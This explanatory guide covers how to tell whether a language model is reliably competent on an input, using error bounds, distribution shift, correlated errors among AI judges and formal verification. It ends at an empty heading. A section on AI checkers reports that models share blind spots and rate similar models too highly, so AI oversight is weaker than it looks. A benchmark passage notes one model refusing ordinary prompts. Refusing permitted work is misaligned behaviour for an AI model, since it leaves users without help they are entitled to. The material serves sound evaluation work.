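# How to tell whether a language model's competence extends to a given input

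## What it means for an input to be within a model's competence

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by producing tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The same model may translate contracts, write software and explain tax rules, and it does some of these jobs better than others. Its quality also varies within each job, and the variation does not follow what people find easy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a 2025 example in which the model DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered "2" or "3" in ten independent trials. The correct answer is 1, but nothing in the form of a bare "2" shows that it is wrong.

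An input is within a model's competence if it belongs to a kind of input that the model gets wrong rarely enough for the intended purpose. Applying this definition requires specifying the kind of input, the purpose, the acceptable error rate and, less obviously, what counts as the model.

### What a model learns from, and what it meets later

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that pass a check, such as having the correct final answer to a math problem.

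Few developers publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each training stage of one of its model families. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. The next stage used 100 billion tokens and concentrated on math, code, question answering and instructions. A third used another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, and included many long documents. Post-training used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining amount, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

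A training distribution is the mix of texts, tasks and feedback a model learned from, including how often each kind appeared. The mix changes between training stages, so a model has several training distributions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that an input can be typical of one stage's distribution and outside another's. They give the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format, where pretraining covered the code but fine-tuning did not include the format. If the model fails on this input, it has failed to follow the instruction but may still have the knowledge. Rewording the request might fix that failure, but it would not help if the model lacked a fact that was missing from every stage.

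A task family is the set of inputs that a claim of competence covers, such as all additions of two ten-digit numbers. The tested range is the part of that family that tests have sampled well enough to estimate the error rate. It may be much smaller than the family, and it may differ greatly from the inputs the model receives in use. Even when the inputs are identical, the standard for a correct answer can differ between testing and use. A test that accepts only an exact match will count more errors than a user who accepts any correct phrasing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution for language models.

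### Reliable competence

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, define reliability as a model's capacity to perform its intended functions "accurately, consistently, and robustly", especially under difficult conditions. That is a fair description of the goal, but nobody can decide from it whether to use a model on Monday's invoices. For that one needs a number. Reliable competence is an error rate below the level that a stated use can tolerate, on a stated kind of input. Write f for the model, D for the distribution of inputs in the use, and τ for the tolerated error rate. The condition is

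Pr( f answers X wrongly ) < τ, for X drawn from D.

If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the left-hand side is what *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls the true risk. People observe only the empirical risk, which is the average over a limited sample. The empirical risk approaches the true risk as the sample grows, provided that the sample and the inputs in use come from the same distribution, and much of the difficulty of judging a model comes from that condition.

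How a model is used determines the tolerance τ. Someone who reads every line of a draft might accept an error in one paragraph out of twenty, while a program that posts payments without human review might need an error rate below one in ten thousand. A model with the same error rate in both uses can therefore be competent for drafting but not for posting payments.

A claim about competence also needs to name the model and give a date. In April 2026, according to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each attempted 200 Snowflake puzzles, a relative of sudoku, and solved none. By October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always solved hard puzzles of the same type. The two puzzle sets came from different versions of the generator, so the figures do not measure progress exactly, but a claim in April that language models cannot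 solve these puzzles would have been out of date within six months.

### Familiarity is something else

Competence often goes together with familiarity, meaning how closely an input resembles what the model learned from, but they are not the same thing. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short programming problems. The top models solved all of them in Python, an extremely familiar language. On the same problems in five esoteric languages, which their inventors made awkward on purpose, scores ranged from 0 to about 11%. One of these languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and GitHub lists 2,028 repositories under its name, compared with 684,596 for Python.

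A follow-up study took Brainfuck out of the second category. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models edit files, run programs locally as often as they needed and submit up to three attempts per problem. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting had solved 2.5% of the Brainfuck problems from the documentation alone, but in this setup it solved 98.8%, or 79 of 80. It mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck, and when the researchers forbade that, it solved 29 of the 80. The agent seems to have turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. The competence still extended to Brainfuck problems, though it belonged to the model together with its tools, because a person deciding whether to rely on the agent would still have given it a Brainfuck problem and received a correct answer.

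Sharma and colleagues also show that an agent's score on familiar tasks may be a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar ones. Their six agents all scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used test built from real software projects, but their averages on four esoteric programming languages ranged from 11% to nearly 100%.

Inputs that are familiar but handled badly are probably the most dangerous in practice, because nothing about them looks suspicious. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) altered 30 such riddles to remove the trick. In its version the cowboy leaves on Monday, simply because Friday plus three days is Monday. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions,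 while human participants averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the worse it tended to do on the altered version. The study ran every model without extended reasoning, so the figures may not apply to models that work through a problem at length before answering. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Models solved the classics with near-perfect accuracy, then repeated the stock solutions on variants where they no longer fitted.

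The question about the cowboy leaving on Monday also shows why a claim of competence must state its task family. The question is a short word problem, a piece of calendar arithmetic, and an altered version of a famous riddle. A model's error rates on these families may differ, so a good score on short word problems would be weak evidence that it can answer this question correctly.

### Kinds of distribution shift

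Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it now receives. An out-of-distribution input is one that comes from a different source than a named reference distribution. The name is essential, since "out of distribution" with no reference is like "to the left" with no viewpoint. For language models, a shift can take at least these forms:

| What shifts | Inputs in the test | Inputs in use |
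|---|---|---|
| Wording | Questions in edited English | The same questions with typos and slang |
| Subject | Questions about employment law | Questions about maritime law |
| Task | Summarize a report | Find the errors in a report |
| Length | Additions of ten-digit numbers | Additions of thirty-digit numbers |
| Time | Questions about this year's tax rules | The same questions after the rules change |

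Statisticians sort shifts by what happens to the correct answer. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to any given input stays the same, so P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. Inputs with typos and longer sums are examples. In what Tamang and colleagues call semantic shift, P(Y|X) changes. New tax rules, for example, make last year's correct answer wrong even though the question is worded the same. Inspecting the wording cannot reveal this change, so no detector of unusual inputs can catch every error caused by the passage of time.

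Where the shift occurs also matters. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) distinguishes shifts between pretraining data, later training data and test data. A model can pass a test that differs from its fine-tuning data because pretraining covered the material. Shifts can also occur together. Wang and colleagues describe a clinician who asks about a new drug in an unfamiliar group of patients, where the subject, facts and task format may all be new.

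Some shifts already exist when a model is tested, because of how people collect examples. Tamang and colleagues mention a handwriting collection whose makers discard illegible characters. A set of test questions with the ambiguous ones removed has the same defect, since users will still ask ambiguous questions.

### The quantities that people measure

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Perplexity turns these token probabilities into a measure of how surprising a whole text is to the model. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token in view of those before it,

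perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ).

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the last probability were 0.001 instead, the perplexity would be 20. Perplexity gives some indication of how familiar the text is to the model. A famous riddle with one word altered may well have a low perplexity, but that is no evidence that the model will answer it correctly.

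Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from these activations, such as whether the model's answer will be right. Another approach compares each new input with a reference set, a stored collection of inputs with known results.

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If it gives 500 answers with 80% confidence and 400 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. But a well-calibrated model's confidence may still not help much in telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

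AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates positive cases from negative ones. It is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a score meant to flag wrong answers gives two wrong answers 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers 0.6 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. The curve plots correct alarms against false alarms as the alarm threshold changes.

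An AUROC means little unless one knows what counted as positive, because detecting wrong answers and detecting inputs from a different source are separate tasks. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that researchers routinely confuse the second task with detecting uncertainty. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, and showed it dogs. A standard score based on the network's internal features distinguished the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats. Conversely, a model can be rightly unsure about an ambiguous input of a familiar kind.

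One possible response to any of these signals is abstention, which means withholding an answer or passing the input to a person or another system.

### Whether the training distribution has a usable edge

Jeremy Howard, who did early work on language models and uses them for most of his code, believes he reaches the edge of the training distribution several times a day when he works on new problems. In a podcast interview partly transcribed in *Highlights from the MLST podcast with Jeremy Howard* (Nick R.J., 2026), he describes models switching from very clever to "worse than stupid": "oh, whoops, I fell outside the training data distribution. It's gone dumb." He compares this to fitting a curve to points, where the curve behaves well among the points but shoots off wildly beyond them. He grants that the distribution is so large, and its parts can be combined in so many ways, that nobody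 yet knows what the limits are.

A commenter in the online discussion *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* disputes the concept more than the experience. If "inside" covers everything anyone has written and anything that could be formed by recombining it, it is unclear what is left outside. One can always say after a failure that the input was outside, but "this explains nothing unless the failures can be predicted in advance". The commenter prefers the explanation that models mostly fail because they lack context about the problem and what the user needs. That explanation can at least be tested by supplying the missing context and seeing whether the failure goes away.

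The objection has merit, as Howard's own treatment of one success shows. Anthropic had Claude write a C compiler in Rust, and Howard counts this as interpolation because the training data included existing compilers and plenty of Rust code. He may be right. But if we judge whether a task was inside the distribution by whether the model succeeded, the distribution can't explain or predict success. The curve-fitting picture doesn't solve this problem, because in a space of very many dimensions almost every new point lies outside the region that the data enclose, including the points a model handles well.

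*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the line between inside and outside the training distribution "blurry" for models trained on web-scale text. Fascendini and her colleagues describe their altered riddles as truly out of distribution, although nearly every word of each riddle was probably in the training data. The riddles use familiar wording but require something unfamiliar. One way around this difficulty is to use a small, known training set. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of machine-written stories with virtually no typos, so misspelled words are outside the distribution by construction. Sharma and Chopra cannot see the training data of the models they study, so they use public repository counts as a proxy. These counts matched the failures of models working from documentation, but they would have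 misled anyone who used them to predict what GPT-5.4 could do with an interpreter and Python.

Howard may well still be right that models of early 2026 failed abruptly on the kind of work he does, and a person doing similar work has reason to be wary. But nobody drew the line he describes beforehand. For practical purposes, a boundary has to be stated before the test, in terms that do not depend on the result. "The model can program unless the language is too exotic" is compatible with any result. A testable claim would be "GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, with file editing and a local interpreter, fails on fewer than 5% of short standard programming tasks in Brainfuck, where a program fails unless it passes all six hidden tests", because a fresh set of problems would be enough to show whether it is wrong.

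## Why checking answers one at a time is not enough

Most people judge a language model by asking it a few questions they know the answers to. If it answers correctly, they start using it for questions they don't know the answers to. This works for a pocket calculator because it applies the same procedure to every pair of numbers. If it multiplies one pair of six-digit numbers correctly, it will almost certainly multiply the next pair correctly. A language model may not use the same procedure for every question, so a correct answer to one doesn't show that it will answer the next correctly.

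### What a clean run of checks establishes

One correct answer shows that the model can answer that question, in that wording, at least some of the time. It may get the same question wrong next time, since language models usually choose each token partly at random. One correct answer is also very weak evidence about a whole task family, because a model that gets 95% of the family wrong will still answer a randomly chosen question correctly one time in twenty.

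More checks help, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a model errs on a share p of inputs, and someone checks n inputs picked at random. The chance that all n answers are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model passes all 50 checks, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 5.8%, because a model with that error rate would pass all 50 one time in twenty. For a larger number of checks n, the bound is close to 3/n.

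| Random checks, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that the unreviewed payments program stays within its limit of one error in ten thousand takes about 30,000 checks without a mistake. At one check a minute, that is 500 hours of work.

These bounds apply to the average over all inputs, and an average can hide a kind of input that the model handles badly. Suppose 2% of a company's invoices are handwritten, and the model misreads half of those. They add only one percentage point to the overall error rate. A random sample of 50 invoices will include no handwritten invoice 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), and no misread handwritten invoice about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). A manager who has seen 50 correct answers might then give the model a box of handwritten invoices and get half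 of them back wrong.

Spot checks are also rarely the random sample of inputs in use that the calculation requires. People tend to ask about things they already know, and the model has often had more chance to learn these because many others have written about them. Theorems on finite testing limit what even a well-drawn sample can establish.

### When the next question is almost the same

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested whether a model that answers one question correctly also gets nearly identical ones right. Its benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants, which rename things, reorder clauses or change details of a picture but keep the same logic and difficulty. The tasks are easy for people. One is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have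 no steam rising from them. At least three out of four people solved each original prompt, typically in about a minute.

Eighteen models answered each prompt six times, without tools. The usual score, single-attempt accuracy, is the share of attempts that are correct. The stricter family score is the chance that all 16 answers are correct when four of the six answers to each of a family's four prompts are drawn at random. For one prompt, the chance that all four drawn answers are correct is 1 if the model got all six right, 1/3 if it got five, 1/15 if it got four, and 0 otherwise. The family score is the product of these chances for the four prompts, and the benchmark averages it over the 136 families. If a model answers 23 of a family's 24 attempts correctly, its single-attempt accuracy there is 96%, but its family score is 33%.

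The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. Their family scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap between the two measures was wider further down the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the family score, partly because it refused to answer some prompts and the benchmark counts refusals as failures. The models seldom lacked the ability altogether, since even the weakest ones solved at least one prompt in nearly every family.

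Some of this drop occurs because a model must succeed 16 times in a row. If the top five had made their errors at random, an accuracy of about 97% would have given a family score of about 60%. They did better than that because their errors were concentrated in relatively few prompts. But concentrated errors are easy to miss in spot checks. Among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, all the failures were on one prompt, and the model answered the other three correctly on every attempt. Someone who picked one prompt at random from such a family and tried it six times would have had a 75% chance of seeing no errors.

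The figures do not estimate how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that had made at least one model fail. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after prompt collection ended, so the selection did not target them. The results also don't show that people are more consistent than models. Human participants attempted only the original prompts, once each, and got 90.8% right. If their errors were independent, they would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time.

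### Correct answers from a process that fails elsewhere

A model can also pass a very large number of checks and then fail when conditions change slightly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained several models from scratch on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and compass directions for the turns in between. One model was trained only on shortest routes. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, 99% of its routes were legal and 97% were the shortest possible, so checking them one by one would have revealed very few errors.

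The researchers then imposed detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with another legal turn. They always left a way to reach the destination, so a driver who knew the streets would have found another route. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, the share of the model's routes that were legal fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance it fell to 8%, and with a 50% chance to zero.

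To find out what had gone wrong, the team reconstructed the street map that the models' routes implied. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. The team concluded that the models had learned an incoherent picture of the city. Many people took the experiment as proof that correct answers can come from a faulty internal picture.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) correct that interpretation in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the activations of another model from the same experiment, which had learned from random routes through the streets instead of the shortest ones. Its internal map was very accurate. For 99.4% of intersections, for example, they could recover exactly which moves were legal. The model went wrong because it lost track of where it was. Its training rides typically began 9 moves from the destination, but the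 rides used to reconstruct the strange map typically began 32 moves away. On long rides that were still far from their destination, the internal signal for the current intersection weakened, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. The model then made an illegal turn that would have been legal at another intersection. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

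So the random-walk model had a good map but sometimes got its position on it wrong. It still produced legal routes 74% of the time when random turns replaced three quarters of its own. The model trained on shortest routes broke down at far lower rates of detour, and a faulty map may still explain its failures. Someone who sees only the routes cannot tell these explanations apart, and on ordinary rides sees no sign that anything is wrong. Correct answers show that the process works under the conditions of the check, so finding out how a model handles detours requires testing it with detours.

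### How people extend one answer to others

Nobody can check every answer a language model gives, so people guess how likely it is to be right. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make these guesses. Survey participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to arithmetic.

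For most random pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimates. This is sensible, since a correct answer about a television comedy is little evidence of competence at arithmetic. The changes they did make were fairly regular. A small language model trained on the survey could predict whether someone's estimate would change with an AUROC of 0.81.

These expectations seem to come from experience with people, but language models can fail in ways that would surprise us in a person. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out a household's marginal propensity to consume. Participants who saw this became more confident that it could do a sum with small whole numbers, but it got the sum wrong. It also kept track of soccer players swapping positions in one question, then failed on an almost identical question with different starting positions.

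The researchers used their trained predictor to simulate how people would choose questions for eight language models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For cautious users, who would rely on a model only if they were at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, behind the much smaller Alpaca 7B with 0.392. The difference is small, the models are old, and people may have become better at predicting models since 2024. But the mechanism is plausible. If a model can do only arithmetic, people will soon notice and use it only for arithmetic. If another model can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, its users will probably trust it with both. They may then get more wrong answers, even though their model is at least as good on every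 question.

### Why checkers miss errors

People don't notice every wrong answer they check, although the arithmetic of spot checks assumes they do. *EduPanel*, a 2026 study of an AI judge that rates teaching videos, planted errors in the judge's output and asked experts to verify it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They also seldom acted on their doubts, revising their own ratings in 21% of cases where the judge was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right.

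If a checker catches only 44% of errors, 50 checks that find none leave an upper bound of about 13% on the model's error rate, compared with 5.8% if the checker caught every error. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 680 checks instead of 300. The catch rate will differ from task to task, and few people who check a model's work know their own.

People miss errors partly because wrong answers look much like right ones. A model learns to produce plausible text, and it writes a false sentence as fluently as a true one. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent wording and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators. Readers therefore can't judge a language model's accuracy by its style, as they often can with a human writer.

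The checker may also know less than the task requires. Someone who asks for a translation into a language they cannot read can judge little more than whether it looks like that language. Even on easy questions, a checker may share the misunderstanding that produced the wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues tried out candidate prompts on people, including one about an event that had never happened. Three of the four participants answered it with the name of a real treaty. Those three would presumably have accepted the same answer from a model.

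### When the checker is another model

Checking is slow, so people increasingly leave it to a second model. This would work well if the two models made unrelated mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often it fails. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

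p₁p₂ + ρ√( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ).

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both will accept only 0.5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured for models' answers, both will accept 2.1%, about four times as many. If the less accurate model also accepts every false claim that the more accurate one accepts, both will accept 5%, and adding the less accurate model as a second check will catch no more false claims.

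Several studies have found that different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, and that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller model from its own family to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B to be right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, with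 known answers, the smaller model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but current models still share blind spots. In one spatial reasoning family in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three prompts combined.

Adding more judges helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes to which a panel of k judges is equivalent:

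k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation).

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such item. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent voters of the same accuracy. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and people dispute some of the items, so the panel may be slightly more accurate than these figures suggest. But the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on every dataset.

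Choosing a checker from a different company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes trained to judge whether a claim is true. For one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, that share rose slightly. Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built specifically for making judgments erred on the same items as general language models.

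Checking is less reliable when the checker sees the answer before forming its own view. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write tests for faulty programs. Tests written from the task description alone caught 25% of the faults, while tests written after the model had seen the faulty code caught 14%. They had removed the most obvious faults beforehand, which probably lowered both figures. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when models wrote tests from buggy code, only about 3% of the tests exposed the bug. Many of the others treated the buggy behavior as correct. It is therefore better to have the checker solve the problem from scratch and compare the two answers than to ask it whether the first answer looks right.

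AI checkers can still catch many errors, especially when their results are combined. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all eleven together caught 93, because some systems caught errors that the best one missed. The combined total counts an error as caught if any system flagged it, whereas a vote among the systems would have discarded many of those catches. But accepting every flag also keeps every false alarm, and Litvak did not measure how many of the systems' roughly 3,600 comments, including duplicates, were false alarms. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

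The contrast between the two panel studies suggests that an objection from any AI checker is a reason to look more closely, but that agreement among all of them is much weaker evidence that an answer is right.

### Work with a complete check

Some checks are complete, meaning that they accept an answer only if it is correct. With such a check, one can test each output and keep those that pass, regardless of how the model arrived at the answer, whether the input resembled its training data, or how often the model fails.

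Machine-checked proof is the clearest case in which an answer can be trusted even if the model is unreliable elsewhere. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes how Google's AlphaProof attempts Mathematical Olympiad problems by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can verify every step. If Lean rejects a proof, AlphaProof tries again until one passes. A thousand failed attempts use computing time but do not make the accepted proof any less certain. A model can therefore contribute to formally verified work on open problems in mathematics and still be unreliable at counting coffee mugs.

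The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, quoted in the article, expects similar systems to work for programming and planning, where formal tools can also check the results. A short program with a street map could easily have supervised the taxi models in this way, testing every turn and rejecting each illegal route, with or without detours. But to confirm that a route was the shortest, the program would have to find the shortest route itself, which would make the model unnecessary.

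Complete checks also have limits. Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement expresses what the person wanted to know. If a model translates the question into formal language, that translation needs checking too. Similarly, a checker can approve a route that is legal on the map but includes a street that closed this morning.

Many checks that look complete are only partial. The most common example is software testing, since passing a test suite shows only that a program works on the cases in the suite. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) examined model-written changes to open-source projects and found that some incorrect ones passed all of a project's tests because the tests did not cover the relevant behavior. Proving that a program meets a formal specification covers every case, but few projects have such a specification.

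| Work | What an automatic check can settle | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether every step is valid | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Program with a formal specification | Whether it meets the specification on every input | Whether the specification covers what users need |
| Program with a test suite | Whether it passes those tests | How it behaves in all other cases |
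| Route or plan | Whether each step is allowed | Whether the map or list of rules is up to date |
| Copying invoices into a database | Whether the items add up to the total | Whether the items match the paper |
| Summary, translation or advice | Very little | Whether it is accurate and leaves out nothing important |

Most chatbot requests belong in the last row, and according to Communications of the ACM, the approach behind AlphaProof does not suit them. Part of such a task may still allow a complete check. For example, a program can confirm that every quotation in a summary appears word for word in the original, so a person can focus on distortions and omissions. For the parts a program cannot check, people have to rely on an estimate of the model's error rate on that kind of input and keep reviewing samples of its output once it is in use.

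## Finding out what the model was trained on

It is easier to estimate a model's error rate on a kind of question if you know roughly how much text on that subject it was trained on. For a few models, anyone can look this up. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its Olmo models, and the training text of two other open model families, RedPajama and SmolLM, is also public. For most widely used models the text is secret, so users have to infer its contents from indirect evidence.

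### Searching a public corpus

Reading a trillion tokens for every query would take far too long, so the first step is to build an index. The usual choice is a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in the alphabetical order of what follows it. Khan and Pandey (2026), in *Cascade*, illustrate the idea with the word "banana". Its suffixes, the stretches that run from some letter to the end of the word, come in this order:

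| Suffix | Starts at letter |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

The array holds only the right-hand column, since the text supplies the rest. All suffixes that begin with "an" are next to each other, so the computer can count them by finding the first and the last. Here there are two. To find each end, it checks whether the phrase belongs before or after the middle of the list, discards the other half, and repeats. Doubling the corpus adds one step, so a trillion tokens need about 40. The phrase can be of any length, whereas a precomputed table of counts grows enormously as phrases get longer. For five-token phrases in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, such a table would already fill 28 terabytes.

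*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) built suffix arrays for several public corpora. The index takes up seven bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for the 1.4 trillion tokens of RedPajama, and building it took two days on a machine with 128 processor cores. Counting a phrase then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Khan and Pandey's newer method uses a graphics processor and indexed a corpus of 238 billion tokens in 37 minutes on a single server. Someone checking Olmo 3 may not need to build an index, because *The COUNT* (2026) comes with phrase counts from all of Dolma 3, the model's pretraining corpus.

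The next step is to count how often phrases from the question occur in the training corpus. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about who wrote the Communist Manifesto, published on February 21, 1848. In their index of RedPajama, "for the Communist" occurs about 56,000 times and "21, 1848" about 4,600 times. Counts soon stop being informative as phrases get longer, so a count of zero for a long phrase is no reason for concern. In one standard set of questions, 21% of the four-token phrases and 44% of the five-token phrases never occur in the corpus, and many of these are as ordinary as "asked king to send him".

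Searching training data by name can return irrelevant passages and miss relevant ones. A search for "Buffalo" finds passages about a city, a football team and an animal, while a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call them "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) labeled the people, places and things mentioned throughout English Wikipedia and compared searches by label with searches by name. As more passages were retrieved for each name, the share about the right thing fell to 84% for exact searches on the standard name, and to 27% for searches that ignored capitalization and included nicknames. For searches by label, the share stayed above 97%, but labeling the corpus of only 3.6 billion tokens took eight powerful graphics processors five days.

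An exact search also misses paraphrases. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches for near matches by allowing words to be replaced, added or dropped. It represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings, and builds variants of the query one word at a time. For "olympics gold medal" it first collects words close to "olympics", then two-word phrases close to "olympics gold", and so on. At each step it drops every variant that does not occur in the corpus, which keeps the number of combinations manageable. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches finish within 0.28 seconds. The method also found test questions in training data that exact searches had missed.

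This still compares texts word by word, so it can miss a passage that makes the same point in entirely different words. To find such passages, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, split the training text of the SmolLM models into 512-token chunks and computed a numerical summary of each chunk's meaning. Their program retrieves the 100 chunks closest to a given text, then compares those chunks with the text in more detail. The similarity scores depend on the text's length and subject, so the researchers divide them by the typical score of new human writing in the same field.

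The last step is to read what the search has found. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automates much of this for Olmo models. The tool takes an answer, finds passages that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. It checks an answer of average length against 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data, in about 4.5 seconds. In one case, the model solved a combinatorics competition problem, but a line of its calculation appeared in the post-training data, so someone who saw only the correct answer might have overestimated the model's competence.

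A match does not show that the document caused the answer, as the OLMoTrace paper warns. It also doesn't show that the answer is true, since the web contains many false sentences. But a user can open the document, see who wrote it and judge whether it supports the claim in context.

### What the counts predict

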